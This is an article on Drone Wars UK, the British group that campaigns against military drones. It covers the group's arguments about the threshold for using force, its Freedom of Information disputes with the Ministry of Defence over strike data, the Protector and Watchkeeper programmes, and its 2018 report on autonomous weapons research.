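# Drone Wars UK: research and campaigning on British military drones and autonomous weapons

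## What Drone Wars UK is and the argument it began with

Drone Wars UK is a small British non-governmental organisation that researches the country's military drones and campaigns against them. It uses the word "drone" for any aircraft with no crew on board, whether people fly it from the ground or software does part of the flying. Chris Cole founded the group in 2010 and still directs it. Much of its work involves using Freedom of Information requests to get data on British drone strikes from the Ministry of Defence (MoD). It also investigates military artificial intelligence and belongs to Stop Killer Robots, an international coalition that wants a treaty on autonomous weapons.

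In *Our Mission, Role and Strategic Aims*, Drone Wars UK undertakes to reduce the harm armed drones do and "eventually end" their use. In the meantime, it asks for parliamentary control over their deployment. The group lists four dangers of drones: they lower the threshold for using force, spread targeted killing (the planned killing of a chosen individual), make military action more secret, and revive the idea that force can settle political conflicts. The first of these claims is also the oldest part of the group's case.

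### Origins, money and staff

Cole directed the Fellowship of Reconciliation, a Christian pacifist organisation, from 2003 to 2010. Pat Gaffney, a former general secretary of the Catholic peace movement Pax Christi, traces the project to 2009 in *Celebrating ten years of Drone Wars UK*. Cole, a Catholic whose study of theology had raised ethical questions about drones, saw then that they were becoming typical of modern warfare and that the public had barely noticed. Gaffney writes as a friend and sits on the group's steering committee. Jones, in a report for the civil liberties organisation Statewatch, dates the founding to the spring of 2010. Cole dates the start of the blog to 1 June that year in an anniversary post by Drone Wars UK (2020).

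The blog opened with questions about whether drones would make it easier to resort to force, shift the risks of war from combatants to civilians, or encourage targeted killing. Other questions were whether the claims about precision were believable and how operating drones would affect the people who did it. Colleagues in the peace movement and elsewhere kept telling Cole that drones were the wrong subject. At first they thought drones too obscure. Later they said that drones were no different from other air power, or that the problem was the policy of targeted killing, not the technology. Cole kept working on drones, but granted in 2020 that all these people "had a good point".

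Drone Wars UK worked from Oxford for years, and its postal address is now a business centre in Shaftesbury, Dorset. *Off the Leash*, its November 2018 report on autonomous drones, carries an Oxford address and acknowledges an Open Society grant. The group also asks readers for donations. Its *The Drone Wars Team* lists one full-time worker, Cole, and two people who each work three days a week. Peter Burt, a researcher formerly at the Nuclear Information Service, covers AI and autonomy, and Eleanor Taylor handles communications and research. The steering committee draws on the established British peace movement, with members from the Campaign for Nuclear Disarmament and formerly of the Campaign Against Arms Trade.

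### How a Reaper crew works, and what would make a weapon autonomous

When Cole started the blog, Britain had one type of armed drone, the Reaper, which the Royal Air Force had flown over Afghanistan since October 2007. Ground staff at an airfield near the fighting launch the aircraft and pass control by satellite to a crew of three. In 2010 that crew sat in the Nevada desert, about 7,500 miles away. A pilot flies the drone, and a sensor operator runs the cameras and watches the pictures. A mission intelligence coordinator passes them information and keeps in touch with troops and commanders. Before a strike, the crew need positive identification of the target and legal clearance. One of them then releases the weapon manually.

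*Off the Leash* adopts the Red Cross definition of an autonomous weapon system as one that can select and attack targets without human intervention. In *Written Evidence (AIW0014)*, Watts urged a parliamentary committee to consider a similar US Department of Defense definition for Britain, under which the weapon, "once activated", selects and engages targets without further intervention. Both definitions depend on who chooses the target. A drone can take off, follow a route and land by itself while a person still makes every decision to fire.

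Cole's early writing blurred this distinction. In 2010 he and two co-authors called Mantis, a BAE Systems prototype, an autonomous drone because it followed a pre-programmed flight path, and they warned in the same pamphlet of future aircraft that would pick their own targets. The distinction also affects the group's arguments, since claims about governments that risk none of their own people apply to both Reapers and autonomous weapons, but claims about what screens do to human crews don't apply to a weapon that no human fires.

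### "Convenient Killing"

Both claims appear in *Convenient Killing* (2010), a pamphlet by Cole, Dobbing and Hailwood. The Fellowship of Reconciliation published and launched it at a conference on 18 September 2010. Mary Dobbing was a peace worker with a Quaker body, and Amy Hailwood was the Fellowship's education and campaigns officer. The pamphlet mentions Drone Wars UK only in a list of campaign groups at the back, as a blog that monitors drone news.

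The authors worked from newspapers, think-tank papers and the reports of other organisations, and acknowledged that reliable casualty figures were hard to find. For Pakistan, where the CIA carried out the strikes, they cited an estimate by the New America Foundation, a US think tank, that one third of the dead were civilians, and another by Pakistan Body Count of 50 civilians killed for every militant. The first estimate is equivalent to one civilian for every two militants, so the two ratios differ by a factor of 100. The authors called the lower figure conservative and did not try to explain the gap. Their figures for Gaza were firmer but covered only six Israeli drone strikes, in which Human Rights Watch counted 29 civilians killed, eight of them children. For Afghanistan, they quoted the Oxford Research Group's description of the available data as a "chaotic jumble".

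The pamphlet had no casualty figure for British drones. The RAF had three Reapers in Afghanistan and had fired their weapons 97 times by July 2010, but the MoD had refused to say whom those weapons had killed. Everything in the pamphlet about civilian deaths therefore came from American and Israeli operations. Its main demand was that the MoD publish the circumstances and casualties of each British attack.

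The phrase "the 'Playstation' mentality" in the pamphlet's subtitle came from Philip Alston, then the UN special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions. The pamphlet opens with a passage from a *Guardian* article by Alston and the lawyer Hina Shamsi, which it dates to 2 August 2010, although the web address in its footnote gives 8 February. Alston had written of "a risk of developing" such a mentality. Cole and his co-authors went further in their summary, stating as fact that distance from the target "lowers the threshold in regard to launching an attack" and that operators perceive "mere blips on a screen". In their conclusion, they said only that operators "may well" be prone to the mentality.

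*Convenient Killing* uses "a lower threshold" to mean that crew members are less reluctant to fire, and Hailwood meant the same in a Drone Wars UK blog post on the pamphlet's launch. But straight after citing Alston on the PlayStation mentality, the pamphlet quotes him on a different danger, that policy makers who can kill without risk to their own forces will be tempted to stretch the law on whom they may kill. Drone Wars UK later applied the word "threshold" to governments as well. Either claim could be true without the other. For example, scrupulous crews can serve a reckless government.

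### Does distance make crews readier to kill?

Cole and his co-authors' best evidence for the PlayStation mentality was a February 2010 attack on an Afghan convoy that killed 23 civilians. A US military inquiry found that drone operators had "downplayed" the presence of civilians because they wanted the attack to go ahead, which is a serious finding but concerns only one crew.

Peter Lee, an academic who has studied RAF Reaper crews at first hand, gave a very different picture in The Conversation. He described a crew over Afghanistan who had identified a Taliban fighter, obtained legal clearance and were about to fire when the sensor operator thought he glimpsed another person at the edge of the frame. The pilot had seen nobody and the rules of engagement allowed the shot, but they called it off. A pilot who had killed from both conventional aircraft and the Reaper told Lee that the body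 reacted the same way each time, with a dry mouth and a sick feeling in the stomach. Lee complained that the campaigners had formed their view "without speaking to the operators involved", which is a fair criticism of a desk-based pamphlet. Members of the Commons Defence Committee met crews at RAF Waddington during their 2014 inquiry into remotely piloted aircraft and judged them experienced professionals with a strong sense of what they were doing, not the gamers of popular caricature. Cole would not have accepted that as an independent verdict, since he had already told VICE, in an interview of about 2013, that the committee saw itself as being on the MoD's side.

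A larger body of testimony comes from the United States. Jevglevskaja and Galliott (2019), in *Airmen and Unmanned Aerial Vehicles*, reviewed drone crews' public statements and drew on interviews by Joseph Campo, a US Air Force colonel, with 111 aircrew from 13 squadrons. None of the 111 thought the work comparable to a computer game. Serving aircrew talking to a colonel have an obvious reason to reject the comparison, and the US Air Force also funded the review. But the review also reported that some operators had joined because they liked the idea of playing video games for a living, and that an experienced pilot who trained 19-year-old recruits worried that a generation raised on first-person games might feel the gravity of the work less. Jevglevskaja and Galliott concluded that too few operators have spoken for anyone to generalise confidently either way.

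Research on stress offers less direct evidence. Lee reported that British and American Reaper crews had similar rates of post-traumatic stress disorder to pilots of crewed aircraft, and added that nobody fully understood why. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that crews see only blips on a screen. It does not show that crews hold their fire, though, since exhausted or distressed people can also make bad decisions.

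The group's own strike data provide another check. The Center for the Study of the Drone (2020), a research centre at Bard College in New York, used them to compare RAF Reapers with crewed RAF jets over Iraq and Syria between October 2014 and December 2018. Reapers carried out 398 strikes in 2,423 missions, or about 16%. The jets struck in 1,238 of 2,979 missions, or about 42% (the Center printed 43.1%). If Reaper crews were eager to fire, one would expect a higher rate. But the comparison is rough, because Reapers spend much of their time on surveillance and nobody outside the RAF knows how many chances to fire each kind of crew passed up.

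This evidence is enough to reject the PlayStation mentality as a general description of RAF crews, but not to rule it out in particular people or incidents. Cole had partly conceded this to VICE, saying that some reports showed pilots deeply engaged with the people they watched, while other evidence showed them bored and eager for something to happen. The group's argument has since changed. Detached operators are not among the four dangers in its statement of aims, and its more recent writing focuses on the harm the work does to crews.

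### Do drones make governments readier to fight?

Cole put the threshold argument most plainly in the same interview. War hurts leaders politically, he said, because voters see the coffins come home. He argued that because drones keep a country's own people out of danger, the public will object less, and leaders will find force easier to choose than slow and messy diplomacy and will fight more.

In *The Ethics of Drone Strikes*, Walsh and Schulzke (2015) tested the middle step. They recruited more than 3,000 Americans through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online labour market, and gave each a fictional news story about a planned US attack. The attack used drones, piloted aircraft or ground troops, and its purpose was counterterrorism, stopping mass killings, punishing a foreign state for threatening a key US interest, or saving a government from violent overthrow. Roughly 300 people read each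 of the twelve versions and then said how far they supported the attack.

Support was higher for drones than for ground troops whatever the purpose, as the critics had predicted, and it was also higher for drones than for piloted aircraft. But the increase was fairly small, about as large as the difference in support between men and women. Walsh and Schulzke judged that it would rarely tip public opinion in favour of a war. They also questioned whether a lower threshold for war is always bad, since it might make it easier to intervene against mass killing. Their later book, *Drones and Support for the Use of Force*, reached a similar conclusion and described the effects as "important but nuanced".

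Cole wrote the study up in February 2016 under a headline stating that drones do lower the threshold, without giving the size of the effect. The text, which survives in full as TruePublica's *Drones ‘lower threshold of lethal force’ academic study finds* (2016), is more careful. It reports the authors' reservation and then criticises the design. Cole pointed out that every story involved military force and no version offered a peaceful alternative. This objection is limited, because participants could still refuse to support the attack. His stronger point was that what matters is whether drones lead to force where there would otherwise have been none, and he asked whether the United States would have struck inside Pakistan so often without them.

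No survey can answer that, because surveys measure what the public will tolerate rather than what a cabinet decides. Pakistan offers the best evidence for the threshold argument. By August 2010 the CIA had carried out 149 strikes there, over a third of them that year, although the United States was not openly at war in the country. But nobody can know what the United States would have done there without drones. Lee replied that a lack of drones had never stopped powerful countries from interfering across borders, and that Reapers are too slow and vulnerable to use against any state with competent air defences. Both points limit the argument without refuting it, and Lee accepted that there was "little doubt" that politicians felt the temptation.

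Some military figures accept the reasoning as well. Cole quoted Stanley McChrystal, a former commander of US and NATO forces in Afghanistan, who thought that drones could lower the threshold for lethal force. Cole also quoted an MoD paper, *Future Operating Environment 2035*, which said that remote and automated systems would cut the risk to personnel and so "potentially change the threshold for the use of force". The paper is useful support for the group because it covers all three steps of the argument, but it states only the first, the lower risk to personnel, without hedging. It qualifies the public's response with "may" and the change in the threshold with "potentially".

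The group has given more weight to weaker evidence. Drone Wars UK's *Intervention ‘without the need to consider the human cost’* (2020) published material released under the Freedom of Information Act about Protector, the RAF's successor to the Reaper. The headline described the material as "MoD thinking", but it consisted of presentations that British military personnel had given at a drone technology conference, not policy papers. In one, Colonel Paul Hughes, the chief engineer for Britain's armed drones, set out Protector's equipment, including nine weapons stations and a link to Britain's own Skynet satellites. The quotation in the title came from a speech by another presenter, named Watkinson, who said that with no crew on the aircraft, Britain could weigh only the financial cost of intervening, "without the need to consider the human cost".

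Drone Wars UK acknowledged that the "human cost" Watkinson had in mind was the deaths of pilots, though out of context the line sounds indifferent to civilian deaths. The group argued that leaving out everyone else was revealing. If Watkinson meant pilots, the speech confirms the undisputed first step of the threshold argument, that no crew can die in an aircraft that carries none. Watkinson did not say that Britain would intervene more often as a result.

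### The argument after Ukraine

Drone Wars UK restated its case in *The Strategic Defence Review and Drone Warfare*, published on 30 May 2025, days before the government released its review of the armed forces. It wrote that remote and autonomous systems "encourage war as the first rather than the last option". The claim had broadened since 2010 to cover armed groups as well as states, and it now relied on the spread of the technology. According to the group, only the United States, Britain and Israel had armed drones just over a decade earlier. Jevglevskaja and Galliott report that almost 30 states possessed them or could use them by 2017, so at least the spread is well attested.

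In much of the piece, the group argued that drones were less impressive than their reputation suggested. It accepted that they were causing very large numbers of casualties in Ukraine, but doubted that they were having any strategic effect. Large models such as the Turkish Bayraktar TB2, which commentators had hailed early in the war, had almost vanished from the front because they were easy to shoot down. Jamming brought down thousands of small attack drones. Manufacturers advertised "swarms" that were really groups of drones with several human controllers.

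These doubts about buying drones are reasonable, but they do little to support the threshold argument. Russia invaded Ukraine with a conventional army and has kept fighting despite enormous losses of its own soldiers, so the war cannot show what governments do when none of their people are at risk. A later example has a similar weakness. Drone Wars UK's *Trump attacks Venezuela* linked drone warfare to the US raid of January 2026 that captured President Nicolás Maduro, but it also reported that the raid involved at least 150 aircraft, including crewed bombers and fighter jets.

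British politics has meanwhile moved strongly in favour of drones. *Making the Case for Drones* (BATTLESPACE Updates, 2014) reported that a University of Birmingham commission saw "significant benefits" for national security under proper legal regulation and urged the Ministry of Defence to explain them to the public. The case became urgent with the war in Ukraine. The Ministry of Defence (2024) presented the war as a "new way of war", with low-cost uncrewed systems as its clearest example. The Defence Investment Plan of summer 2026 set aside more than £5 billion for drones and autonomous systems, according to *Britain’s Armed Forces Get £5 Billion Drone Upgrade Under New Defense Plan* (Abdullahi, 2026).

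Many in the field think that is still too little. Al Carns, a former defence minister, warned in PoliticsHome's *The UK Is Lagging Behind 'Everyone' In Drone Production, Warns Al Carns* (2026) that the country was falling dangerously behind. The industry body Autonomous UK blames limited funding and outdated regulations, according to Forces News' *UK falling behind in drone tech and more investment is needed*.

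Carns and Cole are largely answering different questions. Britain may well have too few drones to fight a war like Ukraine's, and a government with plenty of them might still use them too readily elsewhere. The group responds to the military need by proposing to spend the money on diplomacy, which leaves open what a defence minister should do if diplomacy fails. Not everyone who distrusts the enthusiasm for drones shares the group's politics. In *The Drone Trap*, the defence commentator Mark Urban mocked the government's presentation of its plan as "ooh shiny drones", but his objection was that ministers were using drones to distract from how little they had committed to spend on defence.

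## Tracking British drones through Freedom of Information requests

When Cole co-wrote *Convenient Killing*, the MoD would not say whom British drones had killed and released little else about the drones. Cole has since relied mainly on the Freedom of Information Act, which requires public authorities to give anyone the information they request unless an exemption applies. The group sent the MoD the same set of questions about British air operations every quarter to build a dataset from the answers.

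### One request, from question to ruling

On 2 January 2020 Cole sent the MoD six questions, which the First-tier Tribunal (2023) reproduced in its ruling. Five concerned Operation Shader, the British campaign against ISIS in Iraq and Syria, during the last three months of 2019. Cole wanted to know how many missions and hours Reapers and Typhoon jets had flown, how often they had fired, and which weapons they had used. The sixth question was how many sorties Reapers had flown outside Operation Shader during 2019, and where.

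The MoD answered the first five on 17 February and refused the sixth. It cited section 26 of the Act, which exempts information whose release would, or would be likely to, harm the "capability, effectiveness or security" of British or allied forces, and section 27, which protects international relations. Both exemptions are "qualified", meaning that even where release would do harm, the authority must weigh the public interest in secrecy against the public interest in disclosure.

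In March 2020 Drone Wars UK announced that the MoD had revealed Reaper missions outside Operation Shader, but the tribunal's summary of the MoD's reply contains no such admission. The MoD had confirmed that it held the information, which could have been a figure of zero, and the tribunal warned readers not to infer whether the number was zero or higher.

Cole asked the MoD for an internal review of its refusal. The MoD had first argued that release "would be likely to" cause harm, which in law means a significant chance, though it can be below 50%. After the review, it still refused, but now argued that release "would" cause harm. Cole complained in April 2020 to the Information Commissioner, the independent regulator, and the Information Commissioner's Office (2021) sided with the MoD the following January.

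The last stage was an appeal to the First-tier Tribunal, where a panel of three decides the matter afresh. The tribunal heard the case on 8 March 2022. Cole argued it in person but had to leave while the MoD's witness gave evidence in secret, and received only a summary of that evidence. The tribunal ruled on 31 May 2023, almost three and a half years after the request.

Cole argued that releasing a single number could not harm anyone. He said that if the exact figure was too sensitive, the MoD could give a range, and name a region instead of a country. Clive Lewis MP added in a witness statement that ministers were refusing to answer the same questions in Parliament, and that drones needed particular scrutiny because they let one side use force without risk to itself. In *Tribunal upholds MoD refusal to disclose details of UK Reaper drone missions*, Drone Wars UK (2023) pointed out that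 the MoD had once released a count of sorties outside Operation Shader, after questions about the killing of Naweed Hussain, and complained that the tribunal had ignored this precedent.

The MoD's witness, Group Captain James Beldon, relied on the mosaic effect, in which an enemy combines pieces of information that each seem harmless to learn more than any one of them reveals. Reapers usually fly in support of wider operations, so an enemy could take a count of sorties in a region as a sign that other British forces were there. It could then look for those forces, adapt to the drones, or attack the country that hosted them. The tribunal also accepted that a hostile government can pretend not to notice a British flight that nobody has confirmed, but that public confirmation might force it to respond.

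The panel found Beldon credible and dismissed the appeal. It held that disclosing even a range or a region would be dangerous, and that the figure alone would do little for public debate because it would not show what the flights were for or whether they were lawful.

These two findings are hard to reconcile, since the number had to be too limited to inform the public yet revealing enough to cost lives. The panel explained that an enemy could combine it with other information. MPs and researchers could also combine it with other public information, but the panel treated that possibility as an illustration of the risk. Its answer on oversight was weaker. Cole had complained that nobody outside government could check how Britain used Reapers, and the panel replied that military lawyers and commanders vetted Reaper operations in the same way as those of other aircraft, which is a real safeguard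 but an internal one.

Cole had little chance under the existing case law. Tribunals must give "appropriate weight" to the government's assessment of military harm, and a challenger cannot see all the evidence for it. The First-tier Tribunal (2013) had rejected an earlier appeal by Cole, calling the public interest in protecting forces during a conflict "exceptionally weighty". Cole lost again before the First-tier Tribunal (2017) in a case about the location of Britain's Reapers.

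### What the quarterly questions produced

The group had more success obtaining routine figures. In February 2014 Drone Wars UK revealed that Britain had used borrowed American drones to carry out strikes in Afghanistan, which a count of strikes by British aircraft alone would have missed. In April 2015 it published a breakdown by province of British drone strikes in Afghanistan. A 2016 response showed that only 5% of British air strikes in Iraq and Syria were pre-planned. In June 2022 the group published what it called a complete list of British air and drone strikes against ISIS, including drone strikes that the MoD had never reported.

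The unreported strikes are the best evidence that the method worked. Cole later told the tribunal that the data had exposed gaps in the MoD's public strike statements, and that the MoD had confirmed the missing strikes were "omitted in error". The judges did not question his account. It suggests poor record-keeping more than concealment, and the Commissioner's barrister noted that Cole was not alleging a cover-up.

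The group also used the figures to challenge the MoD's description of Reaper as mainly a surveillance aircraft. According to Drone Wars UK's *MoD abruptly ends responding to FoI requests on UK drone operations* (2023), drones had carried out between a third and a half of British air strikes in some periods. Reapers could still have spent most of their time on surveillance, since they struck on only about one mission in six between 2014 and 2018.

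Strike totals also need to be compared carefully. In August 2024 Drone Wars UK put the number of British air strikes in Iraq and Syria at more than 4,300. The Bard College researchers, using the group's data, counted 1,636 by Reapers and jets up to December 2018, and strikes became much rarer after that. The larger figure is most likely a count of individual weapons, and the smaller one a count of missions on which aircraft fired. Cole asked for these separately in his quarterly questions, along with a third measure, the "weapon release event".

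### How the figures stopped

On 3 January 2023 Cole sent the usual questions about the previous quarter. This time the MoD released only the total number of missions and the hours flown. It withheld the number of missions that had entered each country, how often the aircraft had fired, and which weapons they had used. The group's headline that the MoD had ended its responses was therefore too sweeping, although the withheld figures were the most important ones.

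At internal review the MoD changed its legal grounds, saying that the information fell under either section 23 or section 24 of the Act without specifying which. Section 23 covers information from or about the intelligence agencies and special forces, and it is absolute, so there is no public interest test. Section 24 covers other information that must stay secret for national security, and it does require the test. The two cannot both apply, but the courts let an authority cite them as alternatives to avoid revealing whether the agencies or special forces are involved. The Information Commissioner's Office (2023) upheld the refusal on 18 October 2023.

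Cole's appeal reached the tribunal in September 2024. The strongest point in its favour was the MoD's admission to the Commissioner that it could not directly link the earlier releases to harm to British forces in their current operations. Group Captain Redican, the MoD's witness, replied that Russia had since invaded Ukraine, Iran had become more hostile, and Britain was now flying so few strikes that each figure revealed more. He said "a line in the sand" had to be drawn somewhere. But Drone Wars UK's *Drone Wars urges transparency and public oversight of UK military operations* (2024) reports that Redican also agreed, under questioning by the Commissioner's barrister, that other states in the region could assess British aircraft for themselves.

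The First-tier Tribunal dismissed the appeal in *Cole v Information Commissioner & Anor* (2024) on 16 December 2024. It reasoned that the MoD was predicting future risk and did not need to prove past harm. It accepted that there was a substantial public interest in the use of drones for lethal strikes, but held that even a low risk to service personnel could outweigh that interest. It also reasoned, against the appeal, that if a campaigner could use the figures to find gaps in the official record, as Cole had, an enemy could use them to build an increasingly accurate picture.

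The panel took some comfort from the strike statements that the MoD still published. These short statements are now the main public record. On 3 January 2026, RAF Typhoons and French aircraft bombed the tunnels of an underground ISIS store north of Palmyra in Syria. Ten days later, an account appeared on *air strikes against Daesh* (2024), a web page that the MoD updates after strikes. The MoD repeated the account in a monthly list, *RAF air strikes in Iraq and Syria* (2026). The account named the types of aircraft and bomb but gave no number of either. As of 20 November 2026, the web page showed no later strike.

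Some notices take much longer. The MoD took two months to post details of a strike on 4 September 2025, and the group learned of a Reaper strike that June only because an MoD spokesperson told *The Sun*. More seriously, without the quarterly figures, which had exposed the omissions, outsiders can no longer check whether the list is complete.

### Civilian deaths

In July 2011 the group reported that a British drone strike had killed Afghan civilians. In May 2018 the MoD admitted that a drone had killed a civilian in Syria, and two months later the group published *Falling Short*, a critique of how the MoD reports its drone strikes. As of August 2024 the government still maintained that its air campaign against ISIS had killed only that one civilian, although many of the strikes had hit heavily populated areas.

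The group compares this figure with an estimate by Airwars, an organisation that monitors civilian harm, that the whole US-led coalition killed 8,000 to 14,000 civilians in Iraq and Syria. The contrast makes a British total of one hard to believe. But Britain's share can't be calculated from the coalition-wide estimate, because the member countries may not have chosen similar targets or taken similar care.

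The strike data do not show who was hit either. They record that an aircraft fired, and sometimes what it fired, so a bomb on an empty tunnel counts the same as a bomb on an occupied house. To count the dead, investigators need video, witnesses, hospital records or access to the site, and the MoD controls the video.

In January 2023, Cole asked whether the RAF had investigated local reports of civilian casualties from a Reaper strike at Al Bab in northern Syria on 20 December 2022. The MoD replied that September that an investigation had confirmed that no civilians were harmed, but it would not say whether the RAF had conducted it. The investigators may well have been right, but nobody outside government can compare their evidence with the local reports. A similar question remains about the June 2025 strike. The MoD said the strike had killed a known member of ISIS on a motorcycle, while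 local reports also mentioned an injured person whom neither account identified.

### Watchkeeper and the crash list

The group has been just as persistent in asking about the drones' cost and reliability, where the MoD finds it harder to argue that disclosure would endanger lives. It keeps a database of large military drone crashes since 2007. By July 2024, it had counted six crashes of British Reapers, five of which destroyed the aircraft, and eight of Watchkeeper, the Army's unarmed surveillance drone.

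Drone Wars UK had to press the MoD for information about the last Reaper on the list. The drone crash-landed at an undisclosed location in December 2021, and eighteen months later the MoD said it was still awaiting repair. When the group asked again in February 2024, the MoD refused, saying that its annual report would include the information and that answering early would be an unnecessary burden. The group complained to the Information Commissioner, and the MoD then admitted that it had written the aircraft off. The disclosure was minor, but it shows that an appeal can succeed when the information withheld is merely embarrassing.

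A list of crashes is a poor measure of safety without the hours flown. The UK Defence Journal reports that British Reapers have flown more than 173,000 hours, or roughly one crash every 29,000 hours by Drone Wars UK's crash count. Whether that rate is acceptable depends on what the drones fly over, and most of those hours were over war zones.

Watchkeeper is the clearer failure. The MoD awarded the Watchkeeper contract in August 2005, but the drone did not reach Afghanistan until September 2014, the year the British campaign there ended. Drone Wars UK says the Army spent over £1 billion on a drone that "saw almost no service". The government announced in November 2024 that it would scrap the fleet.

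### Protector

Protector, the RAF's replacement for Reaper, has also arrived late and over budget. David Cameron announced it in 2015, and Britain ordered 16 the following year, to enter service in the early 2020s. By the group's figures, the programme's expected lifetime cost rose from £704 million to £1.46 billion by mid-2025. Parliamentary records support the general picture. In September 2025 an MP asked how the programme would move from a red delivery rating to green, and Pollard (2025), in *Unmanned Air Systems*, replied for the MoD that there was no timetable yet for approving the review.

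The longest dispute was about whether the RAF could fly Protector from RAF Waddington in Lincolnshire through "unsegregated" airspace, which it would share with crewed aircraft. From 2018 the group published internal discussions between the MoD and regulators, and in 2020 it reported that the MoD had put pressure on the air safety regulator. The group argued that the crash data undermined the MoD's case.

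That argument had some force, since Protector is an upgraded Reaper. But Reaper never had clearance to fly in unsegregated airspace, and Protector needed it. In spring 2025 the Military Aviation Authority gave Protector a type certificate, the first for any aircraft in its class, according to *Protector RG1 Completes UK Weapons Qualification Testing* (Greet, 2026). The certificate means that the design met the regulator's standard, but Protector has not yet flown long enough over Britain for its record to show whether that standard is strict enough.

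The RAF retired Reaper that September and sent Protectors abroad within weeks, as The Aviationist's *RAF Protector RG1s Have Begun First Known Overseas Deployment* (2025) reported. The Protectors now fly surveillance missions for Operation Shader, apparently from Cyprus. In mid-2026 the MoD told Drone Wars UK that it had received nine of the 16 aircraft, and that Protector had still not met all the milestones for initial operating capability, the stage at which the MoD counts a new system as ready for basic use. Pollard (2026) had given Parliament the same answer in January, in *Unmanned Air Systems*. In February, Pollard (2026) refused to say what the milestones were.

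Drone Wars UK was wrong about Protector's weapons. At the end of May 2026 or later, it wrote that the MoD's reply confirmed that Protector could not yet carry munitions. In the passage it quoted, the MoD said only that the drone was providing surveillance support. According to the UK Defence Journal, the MoD later told Parliament that the Paveway IV guided bomb had been "operationally available" on Protector since March. By June, official photographs showed one under a Protector's wing. By October, ministers had also cleared the Brimstone 3 missile, according to *Brimstone 3 cleared for use on Protector drone* (Allison, 2026).

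Allison also wrote, without giving a source, that Protector had reached initial operating capability. The MoD's last known statement was that it had not. Singsit (2026), in *New RAF Protector drone tracks Russian warships*, nonetheless reported the aircraft's first operational sorties in UK airspace in November. The RAF expects two more Protectors by the end of 2026 and the last of the 16 in 2027, according to Shephard's *RAF Protector fleet grows as UK maritime surveillance role takes shape*.

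## Mapping British research on autonomous weapons

Drone Wars UK used Freedom of Information requests to build a record of what British drones had done. Peter Burt, the group's researcher on AI, also used them to find out what future drones might be able to do. In *Off the Leash*, which Drone Wars UK published in November 2018, Burt tried to identify who in Britain was working on technology that could turn a remotely flown drone into an autonomous weapon. The group later called it a "ground-breaking study" in Peace News.

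Most of the evidence was already public. Burt read MoD strategy papers, trade magazines, company brochures and BAE Systems' job advertisements, and also used Freedom of Information responses and a survey of twelve universities. Burt called the result a "peep behind the curtain" and thought it had probably missed a good deal.

### Taking a drone apart

The Red Cross definition depends on who selects and attacks the target, so Burt looked at what each part of a drone does instead of asking whether the whole aircraft was autonomous. Drawing on a scheme by Vincent Boulanin of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, Burt divided an armed drone's functions into six groups: moving about, looking after itself (detecting faults, managing power), working with people or other machines, adapting its plans, gathering intelligence, and using force. Computers already handled much of the movement,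 and few people object to a drone that flies home when it loses its signal. Only the last group, which runs from detecting a target to firing at it, matters for the definition.

This approach explains how an autonomous weapon could be developed without anyone ordering one. Engineers improve drones a part at a time, and a software upgrade can add a function that the original design lacked. But some functions are harder to automate than others, so a drone with five of the six groups of functions automated could still be very far from having the sixth. In 2018 target recognition software compared sensor data with a library of stored signatures, and it worked only on large or distinctive objects, such as tanks and ships, in uncluttered surroundings. No software could judge whether an attack was proportionate, meaning that the expected harm to civilians was not excessive relative to the military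 gain.

### Who was doing the research

The main government funder was the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory (DSTL), the MoD's research agency. It spent about £14.4 million on unmanned air systems in 2015–16, more than three quarters of it on outside contracts, and another £25.2 million on sensors. One DSTL programme, led by BAE Systems, paid for software that would let one operator run four drone missions at once and for a method of handing a target from a high-flying drone to a smaller one below. At RAF Wyton, intelligence staff were testing a system that used neural networks to predict events from large streams of data.

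Burt judged that, among military companies, the MoD favoured BAE Systems, QinetiQ and Thales. But civilian firms were well ahead of all three in AI, and Burt expected the armed forces to borrow from them.

Seven of the twelve universities reported relevant work, four reported none, and Oxford had not fully answered. The grants with published values total about £3 million. Over a third of that went to three projects at Imperial College. DSTL asked the college to withhold their titles, saying they might reveal future capabilities. Burt acknowledged that some of the listed projects might have nothing to do with drones. The largest grant with a published title, £346,000 from BAE Systems to Liverpool, funded a study of air flow around a frigate.

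### Could software weigh civilian lives?

One of the report's four case studies covers a method for estimating collateral damage that the US military developed and NATO forces also use. Planners first establish that the target is legitimate. They then choose a suitable munition, decide how to deliver it, and examine the target and its surroundings in more detail. Finally, they estimate casualties and look for a time of day that would reduce them. The steps rely on tables drawn from computer models, weapons tests and past combat. A program nicknamed "Bugsplat" cut the work from hours or days to between 15 and 30 minutes.

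Burt asked whether an autonomous drone could run the same steps, and quoted two American military lawyers who thought it could carry out much of the process. Major Jeffrey Thurnher argued that estimating civilian casualties is essentially a matter of numbers. Professor Michael Schmitt suggested programming a weapon with a cautious upper limit on civilian harm for each type of target.

However, the method only determines how senior an officer must approve an attack, and leaves that officer to judge whether the attack is proportionate. An autonomous weapon would have to make that judgement itself. Burt accepted that this capability would be extremely difficult to build, and worried more about an unscrupulous state that might not bother. The case study cites no British project to adapt the method, so it is evidence about a possible future rather than about British research.

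### Taranis

The report's main example was Taranis, a stealth drone that BAE Systems built as a demonstrator, with no plan to put it into production. The MoD and industry had together spent more than £200 million on it since 2006. Taranis flew at the Woomera range in Australia in 2013 and 2014, and a third phase of trials began in 2015.

Taranis had three flight modes. In automatic mode it followed waypoints, much like an airliner's autopilot. Manual control was a rarely used backup. In autonomous mode it plotted its own route inside a permitted area and searched for a target. BAE's lead flight-test engineer said it "does think for itself" within those limits.

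Burt went further and wrote that Taranis "appears to have the capacity to identify and attack targets autonomously". There is good evidence that it could search for targets autonomously, but the evidence that it could attack them is poor. BAE wrote in its own leaflet that the drone would find targets "for verification by mission command". For the claim about attacking, Burt relied on press interviews, including one in which BAE's programme manager, Clive Marrison, said that the rules of engagement would very probably keep a human in charge of target decisions but "could change". BAE was evidently allowing for a change in the rules, but that does not show that Taranis could strike unaided. A diagram elsewhere in the report lists Taranis as an autonomous system with a question mark after its name.

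### Four dangers and a list of demands

Burt gave four reasons to fear such weapons:

- **Unpredictable behaviour.** People often can't trace how a machine-learning system reached a decision, or foresee what it will do in a situation nobody tested.
- **Loss of control.** An enemy could jam or hack a drone, or feed it images designed to fool it.
- **Accidents.** In complicated systems with closely linked parts, some failures are inevitable over time. In 2007 a South African anti-aircraft gun malfunctioned in automatic mode and killed nine soldiers.
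- **Misuse.** Commanders might introduce a weapon in empty terrain and gradually start using it in places full of civilians.

The report's central recommendation was a legal ban on fully autonomous weapons. It also recommended a commitment to human control over every attack, an annual government list of publicly funded research on military autonomy and AI, and a parliamentary investigation. More unusually, it proposed that the government spend as much on using AI to spot early signs of armed conflict as DSTL spent on its AI programmes.

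### The quarrel over a definition

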